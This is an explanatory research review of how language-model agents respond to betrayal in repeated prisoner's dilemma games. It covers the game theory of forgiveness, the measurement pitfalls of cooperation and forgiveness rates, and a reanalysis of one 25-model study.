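# Do language-model agents keep cooperating after betrayal? Evidence from repeated games

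## What is betrayal in a repeated game, and when does forgiving it pay?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Standard examples are price-setting by two competing firms and military spending by two rival states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, both examples better fit the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same players meet many times and know what happened before.

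Large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play it too. Researchers study how they play partly because companies now use them as agents that negotiate and buy things for people, and the other side of a deal may exploit them. A model that keeps cooperating after being exploited might have a fixed leaning towards cooperation, or it might be making a sensible bet that its partner will start cooperating again. Telling these two apart takes some game theory, because even a selfish player should sometimes forgive.

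### The game, and how a language model plays it

The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 date back to the computer tournaments that political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the player whose moves label the rows.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting than by cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). In the repeated game, two players' combined score must also be lower when one exploits the other (5 + 0) than when both cooperate (3 + 3), as Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) explain in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*. Otherwise the players could do better by taking turns at exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout.

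An opponent betrays a player by defecting in a round where the player cooperates. The betrayed player gets 0 and the opponent gets 5. If both defect, neither has betrayed the other.

A language model plays these games as text. A program sends it a prompt with the rules, the history of earlier rounds and a request for a move. The program extracts the move from the reply, pairs it with the opponent's move, adds the result to the history and sends the longer prompt for the next round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) includes an example from a ten-round game. The options are labelled J and F instead of "cooperate" and "defect", so that the labels don't reveal which option is cooperative. Both players chose J, the cooperative option, in rounds 1 to 4. In rounds 5 and 6, the model chose J again and the other player chose F.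 The prompt ends with a request for a move in round 7. One sample reply chooses J, with the explanation that mutual cooperation benefits both players in the long run.

Researchers word these prompts differently, and some of the differences affect what counts as selfish play. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, told each model that its goal was to maximise its total score, and asked for a written rationale before the move. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, told each model only that its final reward was the sum of its points, and allowed a one-letter answer with no explanation. Singh and colleagues named the game in the first line of the prompt, which may well lead the model to draw on what its training text contained about that game.

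### Six strategies and the price of unconditional cooperation

A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history. Six are common in this literature. Always cooperate and always defect ignore the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same but sometimes cooperates after a defection, one time in ten in the version that Payne and Alloui-Cros programmed. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects in every later round. Win-stay-lose-shift starts by cooperating, repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0.

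The table shows how each strategy reacts, and what it earns over ten rounds against an opponent that always defects.

| Strategy | Next move after a betrayal | Next move after mutual defection | Points in ten rounds against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Defect | Cooperate | 5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (10%) | Cooperate one time in ten | Cooperate one time in ten | 8.1 on average |
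| Tit-for-tat | Defect | Defect | 9 |
| Grim trigger | Defect | Defect | 9 |
| Always defect | Does not arise | Defect | 10 |

Against an opponent that always defects for ten rounds, always cooperate earns nothing and gives its opponent 50 points. Tit-for-tat loses the first round 0 to 5 and then earns 1 point in each of the other nine, for a total of 9, one point less than if it had defected from the start. Cooperation earns more when the opponent is tit-for-tat. Over ten rounds, a player that always defects against it earns 14 points (5 and then nine 1s), while a player that always cooperates earns 30.

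From here on, forgiving a betrayal means cooperating in the very next round. Of the six strategies, only always cooperate does so reliably. Axelrod used the word differently and counted tit-for-tat as forgiving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains his sense as a willingness to cooperate with past defectors, provided they did not defect in the round just before. After a defection, tit-for-tat cooperates only once the opponent has cooperated.

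Tit-for-tat resumes cooperating only after the other player does, so it loses points when players can defect by accident. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other copies the defection in the next round, just as the first goes back to cooperating, and they alternate defections for the rest of the game. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident at the wrong moment can lock them into mutual defection, at 1 point a round. Generous tit-for-tat is designed to break this cycle by sometimes cooperating after a defection.

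### Known and unknown endings

Whether cooperation makes sense for a selfish player depends heavily on what the players know about the end of the game.

Suppose both players know the game lasts ten rounds. In round 10, no later round can be affected, so each player defects because it earns more whatever the other does: 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both players can foresee this in round 9, and since nothing they do then will change round 10, they defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. It leaves two selfish players with 10 points each, when cooperating throughout would have given them 30 each.

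People do not play this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games of indefinite length, except in the final few rounds. One response is that the argument requires too much certainty. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on, and must stay certain even after the other has cooperated for nine rounds, which the theory predicts nobody would do.

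Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied what happens when that certainty is slightly weaker. In their model, one player believes there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat. An ordinary selfish player then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because a single defection against a cooperator would reveal that they are selfish, and both players would defect from then on. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the size of the initial doubt but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, selfish players therefore cooperate most of the time. Andreoni and Miller tested this model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor.

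The theorem is less useful for the short games that language models usually play. Rescaled to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the proof guarantees that the imitator will keep cooperating with a cooperative partner only if more than 6/r + 2 rounds remain, where r is the probability that the partner assigns to tit-for-tat. If r is 1/10, more than 62 rounds must remain. In a ten-round game, r would have to exceed 3/4 for the guarantee to apply at all. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are not tight, so cooperation may well be rational in shorter games too.

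Uncertainty about the length of the game has a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible in equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A prompt with "at least 10 rounds" therefore poses a different problem from one with "10 rounds", and Pal and colleagues tested both.

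The cleanest way to remove the last round is to let the game continue after each round with a fixed probability p. Suppose that the opponent plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates expects

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p).

A player who defects now gets 5 once, and then 1 in every later round, because grim trigger never relents:

5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p/(1 − p).

Multiplying both by (1 − p) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + p, which simplifies to 4p ≥ 2, so p must be at least 1/2. This threshold equals (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), the gain from defecting once divided by the difference between 5 and the punishment payoff. At or above it, two grim-trigger players can cooperate indefinitely because neither has a selfish reason to stop.

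More forgiving strategies deter defection only when the game is more likely to continue. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once and then return to cooperating, which gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round. If p is the probability of another round, this is unprofitable only if 3p ≥ 2, so p must be at least 2/3. Against win-stay-lose-shift, the defector gains 2 points, loses 2 in a round of mutual defection, and then the opponent cooperates again. Defecting is therefore worthwhile if there is any chance that the game ends before the round of mutual defection. The main selfish argument against forgiving quickly is that a reputation for it invites exploitation.

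Experiments have covered much of this range. Payne and Alloui-Cros stopped the game after each round with probability 10%, 25% or 75%. Singh and colleagues used 5%, and also ran a version with a known length of 50 rounds. Pal and colleagues mentioned four stopping probabilities in their prompts, the highest of which was 50%, exactly grim trigger's threshold.

### When forgiving is the selfish choice

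In the model of Kreps and colleagues, a tit-for-tat player never makes mistakes. An opponent that defects after a run of mutual cooperation therefore cannot be a tit-for-tat player, and a selfish player has no reason to expect it to cooperate again. Forgiving a defection can make sense for a selfish player only if opponents can defect by mistake.

Suppose the opponent has just betrayed a player who had been cooperating, and n rounds remain. With probability q, the opponent is a tit-for-tat player who slipped and will not slip again. Otherwise, it will defect in every remaining round. The player can either forgive, by cooperating now and then copying the opponent's last move, or defect to the end.

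If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, it will cooperate in the next round because it copies the player's last move, which was cooperation. Forgiving then restores mutual cooperation and earns 3 points in each of the n remaining rounds, or 3n in total. Defecting to the end earns 5 points in the first of those rounds and 1 point in each of the other n − 1, or n + 4 in total.

If the opponent always defects, forgiving earns 0 points in the next round and 1 point in each round after that, for a total of n − 1 over the n remaining rounds. Defecting in all of them earns n.

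| Plan | Opponent is tit-for-tat and slipped | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Forgive, then copy | 3n | n − 1 |
| Defect to the end | n + 4 | n |

Forgiving is thus better by 2n − 4 points with probability q, and worse by 1 point with probability 1 − q. Its expected advantage is

q(2n − 4) − (1 − q) = q(2n − 3) − 1,

which is positive when q > 1/(2n − 3), as long as 2n − 3 is positive.

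With five rounds left, the threshold is 1/7. Forgiving risks 1 point to gain 6, so a player who thinks it about 15% likely that the betrayal was a slip should prefer forgiving to defecting for the rest of the game. The threshold falls to 1/15 with nine rounds left, the most there can be after a betrayal in a ten-round game, and rises to 1/3 with three left. In the last round, n = 1 and the expected advantage is −q − 1, which is negative for every q, so forgiving is worse whatever the player believes about the opponent.

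The formula also works for games with an unknown end if n is the expected number of rounds left, 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability of continuing, because every payoff in the table is linear in n. With a 10% stopping probability, n is 10 and the threshold is 1/17. At 25%, n is 4 and the threshold is 1/5. At 50% the threshold reaches 1, and at 75% no value of q is high enough.

This comparison somewhat overstates the case for forgiveness, because it omits a plan that tests the opponent first. A tit-for-tat player that defected by mistake will cooperate in the next round whatever the betrayed player does, so the betrayed player can defect once and return to cooperation only if the opponent cooperated in that round. Against tit-for-tat, this earns 5, then 0 when the opponent retaliates, then 3 in each remaining round. The total is 3n − 1, which is 1 point less than forgiving at once. Against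 a defector, it earns n, which is 1 point more. With three or more rounds left, immediate forgiveness beats this plan only when q is above 1/2, so a shrewd selfish player would often retaliate first and reconcile afterwards.

But the plan relies on a forgiving opponent. If the slip came from a grim-trigger player that still considers the other side blameless, retaliating even once ends cooperation for good. The choice is again between forgiving at once and defecting to the end, and the threshold returns to 1/(2n − 3). How readily a selfish player should forgive therefore depends on both how likely the betrayal was to be a mistake and how the opponent is likely to respond to retaliation.

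With two rounds left, the formula gives a threshold of 1, so forgiving and then copying can at best tie with defecting twice. A player can do better by forgiving now to set up a betrayal in the final round. Against a tit-for-tat player who slipped, this scores 3 + 5, while defecting twice scores 5 + 1. Forgiving and then betraying beats defecting twice on average if q > 1/3.

### What one forgiving move leaves open

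Affonso's example prompt shows how much the decision to forgive depends on q. Four rounds remain, including round 7, so on the simple comparison forgiving pays if q is above 1/5. The sample reply that cooperates for the sake of the long run could be sound on those terms. But the other player defected in both round 5 and round 6. Since the model had cooperated in round 5, a tit-for-tat player would have defected in round 6 only by slipping a second time. If q was 1/2 after the first betrayal and such a player slips one time in ten, the second betrayal lowers q to 1/11, and forgiving no longer pays. With a high enough starting q, the same calculation would still favor forgiving. We therefore can't tell from the move alone what the model believed or whether it did any calculation.

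A forgiving move has two broad explanations. One is payoff optimisation, which means choosing the moves that maximise one's own expected total, given beliefs about the opponent. The other is a behavioural disposition, a stable tendency to act a certain way even when the payoffs no longer favour it. In the middle of a ten-round game, both can produce the same forgiving move or the same retaliation. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something that affects one but not the other.

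Varying the horizon is an obvious way to test whether an agent forgives to maximise its payoff or is simply disposed to forgive. An optimiser with steady beliefs should forgive less as a known end approaches, and never in the last round. Changing "10 rounds" to "at least 10 rounds" in the prompt should stop it from treating round 10 differently. Raising the stopping probability from 1% to 50% should nearly eliminate its forgiveness. An agent disposed to forgive should keep forgiving at about the same rate through all of these changes.

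Changing the payoffs also changes when forgiving pays. Pal and colleagues ran a series of games that pay 10 for mutual cooperation, 0 to a betrayed player, 10 + x to the betrayer and x for mutual defection, with x rising in steps from 0 to 10. Grim trigger then sustains cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least x/10. With five rounds left, the derivation above implies that forgiving pays only if q exceeds x/(4(10 − x)), which is 1/36 at x = 1 and 1/4 at x = 5. The threshold reaches 1 at x = 8, so forgiving cannot pay at that value or above, whatever q is. An agent that maximises its payoff should therefore forgive less often as x rises, while one that forgives by disposition should not.

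Varying the opponent only partly helps to distinguish payoff optimisation from a disposition to cooperate. An optimiser should stop forgiving a program that has defected many times in a row, and should readily forgive one that it knows is prone to error. But a model that copies its opponent out of habit, without regard to points, will also treat cooperators and defectors differently, so treating them differently is consistent with both explanations. Cooperating with everyone, including an opponent that has never cooperated, is strong evidence against payoff optimisation.

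Affonso similarly distinguishes "terminal-value" cooperation, which a model pursues for its own sake, from "strategic" cooperation, which it keeps up only while the other player can still punish or reward it. He also concedes that models which cooperate in the final round might simply not be inclined to apply backward induction. That explanation is more plausible in round 5 than in round 10. Defecting early in a game of known length requires reasoning through what the other player will do in later rounds, and a model can fail to do this without being attached to cooperation. In the last round, it only has to see that 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. A model that can do that and still cooperates is either not trying to maximise its own points or not applying what it can work out.

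## How is cooperation after betrayal measured?

Researchers most often quote the cooperation rate, the share of all rounds in which a model cooperates. It counts every cooperative move equally, whatever the opponent did beforehand, so two models can have the same rate but respond to betrayal in opposite ways.

In an invented example, two models, A and B, each play ten rounds against a program that defects in rounds 3, 6 and 9 whatever they do (C is cooperate, D is defect).

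| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| Model A | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |
| Model B | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C |

Both models cooperate in seven rounds out of ten, and with the usual payoffs both score 27 points. The program betrays each model three times. Model A retaliates each time, while model B responds by cooperating. Model B's three defections all come right after mutual cooperation.

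### Conditional rates

To separate A from B, we have to sort the rounds by what the opponent did just before. The reciprocation rate, P(C|C), is the number of times the model cooperated right after the opponent cooperated, divided by the number of rounds that followed a cooperation by the opponent. The forgiveness rate, P(C|D), is the same fraction for rounds that followed a defection. Affonso calls the difference the reciprocity index:

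reciprocity index = P(C|C) − P(C|D).

Model A has a reciprocation rate of 100%, a forgiveness rate of 0% and an index of +100 percentage points. The corresponding figures for Model B are 50%, 100% and −50 percentage points.

The first round counts towards the cooperation rate but not towards either conditional rate, because no round comes before it. This makes a large difference in very short games. When Payne and Alloui-Cros gave matches a 75% chance of ending after each round, about three quarters of all moves were made in the first round, so the cooperation rate in that condition mostly measures how often a model cooperates in the first round.

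Researchers don't agree on what "forgiving" means, either. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, score a player as less forgiving if it keeps defecting after its opponent has defected and then returned to cooperating. Like Axelrod, they therefore class tit-for-tat as forgiving, whereas its forgiveness rate is zero on Affonso's measure. The same play by a model could therefore be rated forgiving in one paper and unforgiving in the other.

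### Conditioning on both players' moves

P(C|D) also doesn't account for what the model did in the previous round, so it counts a fresh betrayal the same way as a round of mutual defection, even the eighth in a row.

Payne and Alloui-Cros avoid this by computing a "strategic fingerprint" of four probabilities, each the chance that the model cooperates after one of the four possible outcomes of the last round. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) describes a memory-one strategy, which depends only on the last round, with five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round, p₀, and the probabilities of cooperating after each outcome, p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD. The first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the opponent's, so p_CD measures cooperation after betrayal.

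| Strategy | p₀ | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (10%) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grim trigger belongs in this table only if nobody makes mistakes. A grim-trigger player has to remember whether the opponent has ever defected. One round of memory is enough if the player never defects for any other reason, because its own last move then shows whether it was already punishing the opponent. But suppose a punishing player cooperates by accident in a round when the opponent also cooperates. The memory-one version goes back to cooperating because the last round was mutual cooperation, whereas real grim trigger keeps defecting.

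The forgiveness rate is a weighted average of two of these probabilities:

P(C|D) = w · p_CD + (1 − w) · p_DD,

where w is the share of the opponent's defections that were betrayals. The weight depends on the opponent and on the length of the game, so the forgiveness rate can be badly off in either direction.

Against a program that always defects, win-stay-lose-shift alternates between cooperating and defecting. Over ten rounds, nine of its moves follow a defection by the program, and four of those nine are cooperative, which gives a forgiveness rate of 44%. But all four follow mutual defection, so it never cooperates straight after a betrayal.

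The opposite error is probably more common. Suppose a model forgives half of all betrayals but never cooperates again once it has defected. Against the same program, it is betrayed about twice on average and forgives one of those betrayals, and both players defect in the remaining rounds. Its forgiveness rate is about 11% in a ten-round game and 1% in a hundred-round game, although its post-betrayal cooperation is 50% in both. A low P(C|D) is therefore weak evidence that a model punishes fresh betrayals if the data include many matches against constant defectors.

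### Choosing the opponent

A model can only respond to betrayals that happen, and how many happen depends on whom it plays.

| Opponent | What determines the number of betrayals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted strategy | The script and the model's own moves | Many scripts never defect first |
| Program that defects once | The experimenter | One fresh betrayal per match |
| Random defector | A fixed probability, and how often the model cooperates | Forgiving never pays |
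| Another model | Both models | Every pairing is a different test |
| Copy of the same model | The model alone | Cooperative copies never betray each other |

Scripted opponents are the most common choice. Affonso wrote 13 of them for the prisoner's dilemma. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses five, and its prompt names neither the game nor the opponent's strategy, so the model has to infer both from the moves. A script follows the same rules against every model, but its moves can depend on what the model does. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, for example, defect only if the model defects first. It's debatable whether cooperating after that retaliation is forgiveness or something more like an apology.

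An experimenter can fix the timing of a betrayal by having a program cooperate in every round but one. This design most directly measures cooperation after betrayal, and the later rounds show how long any retaliation lasts. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that Akata and colleagues studied how GPT-4 responds to a single defection. Moving the defection to a later round would show whether forgiveness declines as the end of the match approaches. However, each match yields only one observation of how the model responds to betrayal.

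Opponents that defect at random supply many more betrayals. Fontana and colleagues matched three models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5) with programs that cooperated with a fixed probability in each round. They varied that probability from 0 to 1 and ran 100 games of 100 rounds at each setting. Since such a program ignores the model's moves, forgiving it can't restore cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always cooperating with a program that defects 10% of the time earns 2.7 points a round on average, while always defecting earns 4.6. A model that still forgives after dozens of rounds either hasn't inferred that defecting earns more or isn't maximising its points. Forgiving in the first few rounds may be reasonable, because the model can't yet tell whether its opponent will respond to its moves.

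Matches between different models are closer to how companies may end up using models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of six models. In such matches, a model's forgiveness rate depends partly on its partners, because aggressive partners betray it often and timid ones hardly ever do. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the mix of players also changed, because successful strategies multiplied from one phase to the next. By the fourth phase of the tournament with a 75% stopping probability, the 24 players were 17 copies of Gemini and 7 copies of a tit-for-tat variant that opens with a defection. The fingerprints from that tournament therefore partly reflect the changing mix of players.

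Self-play is the least informative design for measuring cooperation after betrayal. If two copies of a model cooperate in every round, the opponent never defects, so P(C|D) is undefined (zero divided by zero). Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and grim trigger all cooperate in every round when they play themselves, even though always cooperate would forgive any betrayal and grim trigger would forgive none.

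Adding errors would help, because if the program running the game occasionally flips a move, even two constant cooperators will sometimes appear to betray each other. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies* formalizes this for endless games. Without errors, two deterministic players settle into a fixed cycle, which may never include a betrayal. With any error rate above zero and up to one half, the long-run share of rounds spent in each of the four states no longer depends on how the match began.

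### Inferring a strategy from the moves

Some researchers also try to identify which named strategy a model is playing. Economists usually do this with the strategy frequency estimation method, which Anwar and Georgalos trace to work on human players by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011).

The researcher first draws up a list of candidate strategies. The method assumes that each player follows one of them but departs from it by mistake now and then. If a player makes the prescribed move with probability β, and a match contains a moves that fit strategy s and b moves that don't, the probability of that sequence under s is β^a (1 − β)^b. The player's strategy is unknown, so the method takes an average over the list, weighted by the share φ_s of players who use each strategy:

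L = Σ φ_s β^(a_s) (1 − β)^(b_s).

It then fits a mixture model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the shares and the value of β that make the observed matches most probable.

Suppose the opponent defects only in round 5 of a ten-round match, and the model defects only in round 6. Tit-for-tat fits all ten of the model's moves. Always cooperate fits nine. Grim trigger fits six, because it would have kept defecting until the end. If β is 0.9, the probabilities of the model's moves under these strategies are 0.35, 0.039 and 0.00005. The moves are nine times as likely under tit-for-tat as under always cooperate, entirely because of round 6. If the opponent had never defected, all three strategies would fit equally well, and the method could divide the shares among them in any way.

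In an experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When people could chat with the model, they cooperated in about 85% of rounds. Anwar and Georgalos caution that few matches departed from cooperation, so their estimates identify strategies consistent with the play but do not cleanly separate unconditional from conditional cooperators.

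A similar problem arises when the opponent defects often. Against a program that defects half the time, a grim-trigger player cooperates for two rounds on average and then defects for the rest of the game, so in a hundred-round match it differs from always defect in about two moves. Fontana and colleagues report that models resemble grim trigger against hostile opponents, but that label depends heavily on a couple of cooperative opening moves.

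A list of strategies can also mislead by leaving one out. Fontana and colleagues' list has no generous tit-for-tat, so the method has to treat a model that forgives one betrayal in ten as a tit-for-tat player and count its forgiveness as error. Their scores also need not add up to 1 across strategies, so they can't be read as shares of a population.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, instead trained several kinds of classifier to identify the strategy behind a match. They generated artificial training matches from four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift) and altered 5% of moves at random in some of them. The most accurate classifier on the altered matches was a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step, with an accuracy of about 94%. They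 then applied it to matches played by language models and kept only the cases where it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9.

The 94% applies to artificial players that followed one of the four strategies. Nobody knows which strategy a language model follows, if any, so the labels it receives can't be checked. Grim trigger isn't one of the four strategies, but the classifier still has to give a grim-trigger player one of the four labels, and it may do so with high confidence. The confidence filter may also remove matches where a model responded to betrayal in an unusual way.

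Huynh and colleagues recognised that one sequence can fit several strategies, and added rules that assign every label that fits. This reflects the ambiguity better but makes the totals hard to interpret. Their figures for Mistral Large are 29.9% tit-for-tat, 26.1% always cooperate and 24.3% win-stay-lose-shift. Those three strategies play identically against an opponent that never defects, so I would expect roughly equal shares if many matches contained no defections.

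### Comparing one model with another

Models can be compared fairly only if they face the same opponents, because a model that reciprocates will cooperate more with friendlier partners. But of Affonso's 25 models, sixteen, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, themselves and the scripts, while nine frontier models played only the scripts.

The games should match too, and "betrayal" should have a clear meaning in each. Affonso's conditional rates pool ten games, four of them prisoner's dilemmas. In the harshest of the four, the betrayer gets 7 points and the victim 0, so players who take turns betraying each other average 3.5 points a round, and accepting a betrayal could be part of a profitable rotation. The other six games include four-player public goods games, where there is no single opponent to forgive. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) offers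 a better measure for groups, the probability that an agent cooperates given its own last move and the level of cooperation among its neighbours. With this measure, the closest equivalent to cooperation after betrayal is the cooperation rate among agents that cooperated in the last round while most of their neighbours did not.

Prompt wording can also distort the results. Singh and colleagues point out that a prompt praising defection as a great strategy would heavily bias the data. Even plain labels can distort the results if a model tends to prefer one letter or the option listed first. Affonso draws the labels at random from six pairs of letters and shuffles the order of the options. Huynh and colleagues always call defection "Option A", so in their data a preference for "A" would look like selfishness.

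A model that misreads the game's history may cooperate after a betrayal by mistake, which can look like forgiveness. Fontana and colleagues checked for this by asking their models about the rules, past moves and running totals during play, and accuracy on most questions was between 80% and 100%. Llama 2 did much worse at counting moves and points with an earlier prompt that left out the totals.

Language models usually give different answers to the same prompt, so each match-up needs repeating. Singh and colleagues played every pairing 20 times. Affonso ran five trials of each combination of game and opponent for the sixteen mostly cheaper models, but only one trial of each for the frontier models.

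Adding rounds to each match is no substitute for running more matches, because once a model has settled into mutual defection, its next eight defections largely repeat one decision. Affonso's forgiveness rate for Claude Opus 4.6 uses 179 pairs of consecutive rounds, from at most 72 matches. If each match supplies m pairs and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the estimate is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent pairs. With nine pairs per match and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5, so 179 pairs give about the same precision as 36 independent ones.

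Researchers can account for dependence between rounds of the same match by treating each match as one observation, or by resampling whole matches to see how much the estimate varies. Affonso describes his intervals as Wilson intervals, which use a standard formula for proportions that assumes independent observations. His intervals for cooperation rates agree with a calculation that uses one observation per match, which is the safer approach. For the forgiveness rates he gives only the number of round pairs, so their uncertainty is probably larger than those counts suggest.

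### What the models write about their moves

Many experiments also record the reasoning that a model writes before it moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models code a sample of 3,194 rationales for mentions of the time horizon and of the opponent's likely strategy. They argue that this reasoning drives the decisions, because it affects the moves and its effect differs between models. Fontana and colleagues are more sceptical, and regard a requested explanation as a retrospective justification that may contain errors.

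In Payne and Alloui-Cros's experiment, the models wrote a rationale before each move, but the same underlying tendency could produce both a cooperative rationale and a cooperative move. A better test would be to replace the rationale with one that argues for the other option and check whether the move changes. Payne and Alloui-Cros also told their models to maximise their total score, so a rationale about points may just repeat the instruction. Tewolde and colleagues found that models justified most of their decisions at least partly by self-interest, but those models had also been told to pursue selfish goals.

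## Which of 25 models cooperate after an opponent defects?

Affonso ran 25 language models from seven developers through 38 games. In the cooperation games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most often, in 71.5% of rounds, and GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated least often, in 1.5%. But Opus cooperated only 4.5% of the time after an opponent defected, according to the paper's reciprocity table, and fourteen other models did so more often. The paper's first figure nevertheless describes Opus as cooperating after betrayal.

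### How Affonso ran the games

Most of the 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and coordination problems, aren't relevant to betrayal. The models scored similarly on coordination, with a standard deviation of only 6% of the mean. The cooperation figures come from ten games: the four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games, and three others. In the commons dilemma, players harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. In the diner's dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each person is tempted to order the expensive dish. In the El Farol game, players decide whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of them go.

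Each model's prompt included the number of rounds in the game, usually ten, and the current round, so every model knew when the game would end. Affonso ran 51,906 trials, each a complete match, for $1,950. The frontier models cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial as the cheap ones, so he ran them only against scripts, once per combination.

The scripts affect the results a great deal. Eight of the 13 for the prisoner's dilemma never defect against a player that always cooperates. They include always cooperate, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and both ordinary and generous tit-for-tat. The other five will betray a cooperator:

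- Always defect.
- Random, which cooperates half the time.
- Suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection and then copies.
- Reverse tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection and then does the opposite of the opponent's last move.
- Anti-mirror, which also does the opposite of the opponent's last move.

If a model starts by cooperating, both players will therefore cooperate in every round of most of its matches, and the opponent will defect only in the rest.

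### Where the 71.5% comes from

Affonso doesn't break down the 71.5% by the opponent's previous move, but we can calculate that breakdown from his tables. Opus 4.6 played 72 matches of ten rounds and cooperated in the first round of each. The reciprocity table covers the other nine rounds of each match, 648 in all. Multiplying each rate by its number of rounds gives the number of cooperative moves.

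| What the opponent had just done | Rounds | Rate of cooperation | Cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first round) | 72 | 100% | 72 |
| Cooperated | 469 | 92.8% | 435 |
| Defected | 179 | 4.5% | 8 |
| All rounds | 720 | 71.5% | 515 |

The total matches the published rate exactly. About 8 of Opus's 515 cooperative moves, or 1.6%, came after a defection. If Opus had never cooperated after a defection, its cooperation rate would have been 70.4%, still among the highest in the study.

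Opus's 71.5% cooperation rate against the 13 prisoner's dilemma scripts doesn't require any forgiveness. It falls between the rates for tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which both have a forgiveness rate of zero. Over ten rounds against the same scripts, tit-for-tat would cooperate in about 79% of rounds and grim trigger in about 67%, assuming that scripts with no stated first move open by cooperating.

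Opus's 4.5% forgiveness rate also counts rounds that followed mutual defection, so its rate of cooperation after betrayal could be higher. For example, if only 60 of the 179 defections were betrayals and all eight forgiving moves followed betrayals, Opus would have forgiven 13% of betrayals.

Affonso reports round-by-round cooperation rates for some models, and round 2 offers a partial check on how Opus responds to betrayal. Since Opus always cooperated in round 1, any opponent that opened with a defection betrayed it. Three of the 13 scripted opponents always open with a defection, and the random one does so half the time, so about 27% of matches should begin with a betrayal. That is about 19 of the 72 matches, if the other cooperation games had a similar share. Opus defected in round 2 in 21 matches, so it seems to have retaliated against nearly every opening betrayal, though it may have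 forgiven a few and defected unprovoked in a few other matches. The paper gives only the broader cooperation rate, but Affonso has made all the moves public, so anyone can calculate the rate after betrayal for all 25 models.

### The most forgiving models

The table ranks all 25 models by forgiveness rate. Asterisks mark the nine frontier models that played only against scripts.

| Model | Cooperation rate | After cooperation | After defection |
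|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5* | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.0% | 54.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 49.4% | 70.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Thinking) | 26.5% | 50.1% | 6.6% |
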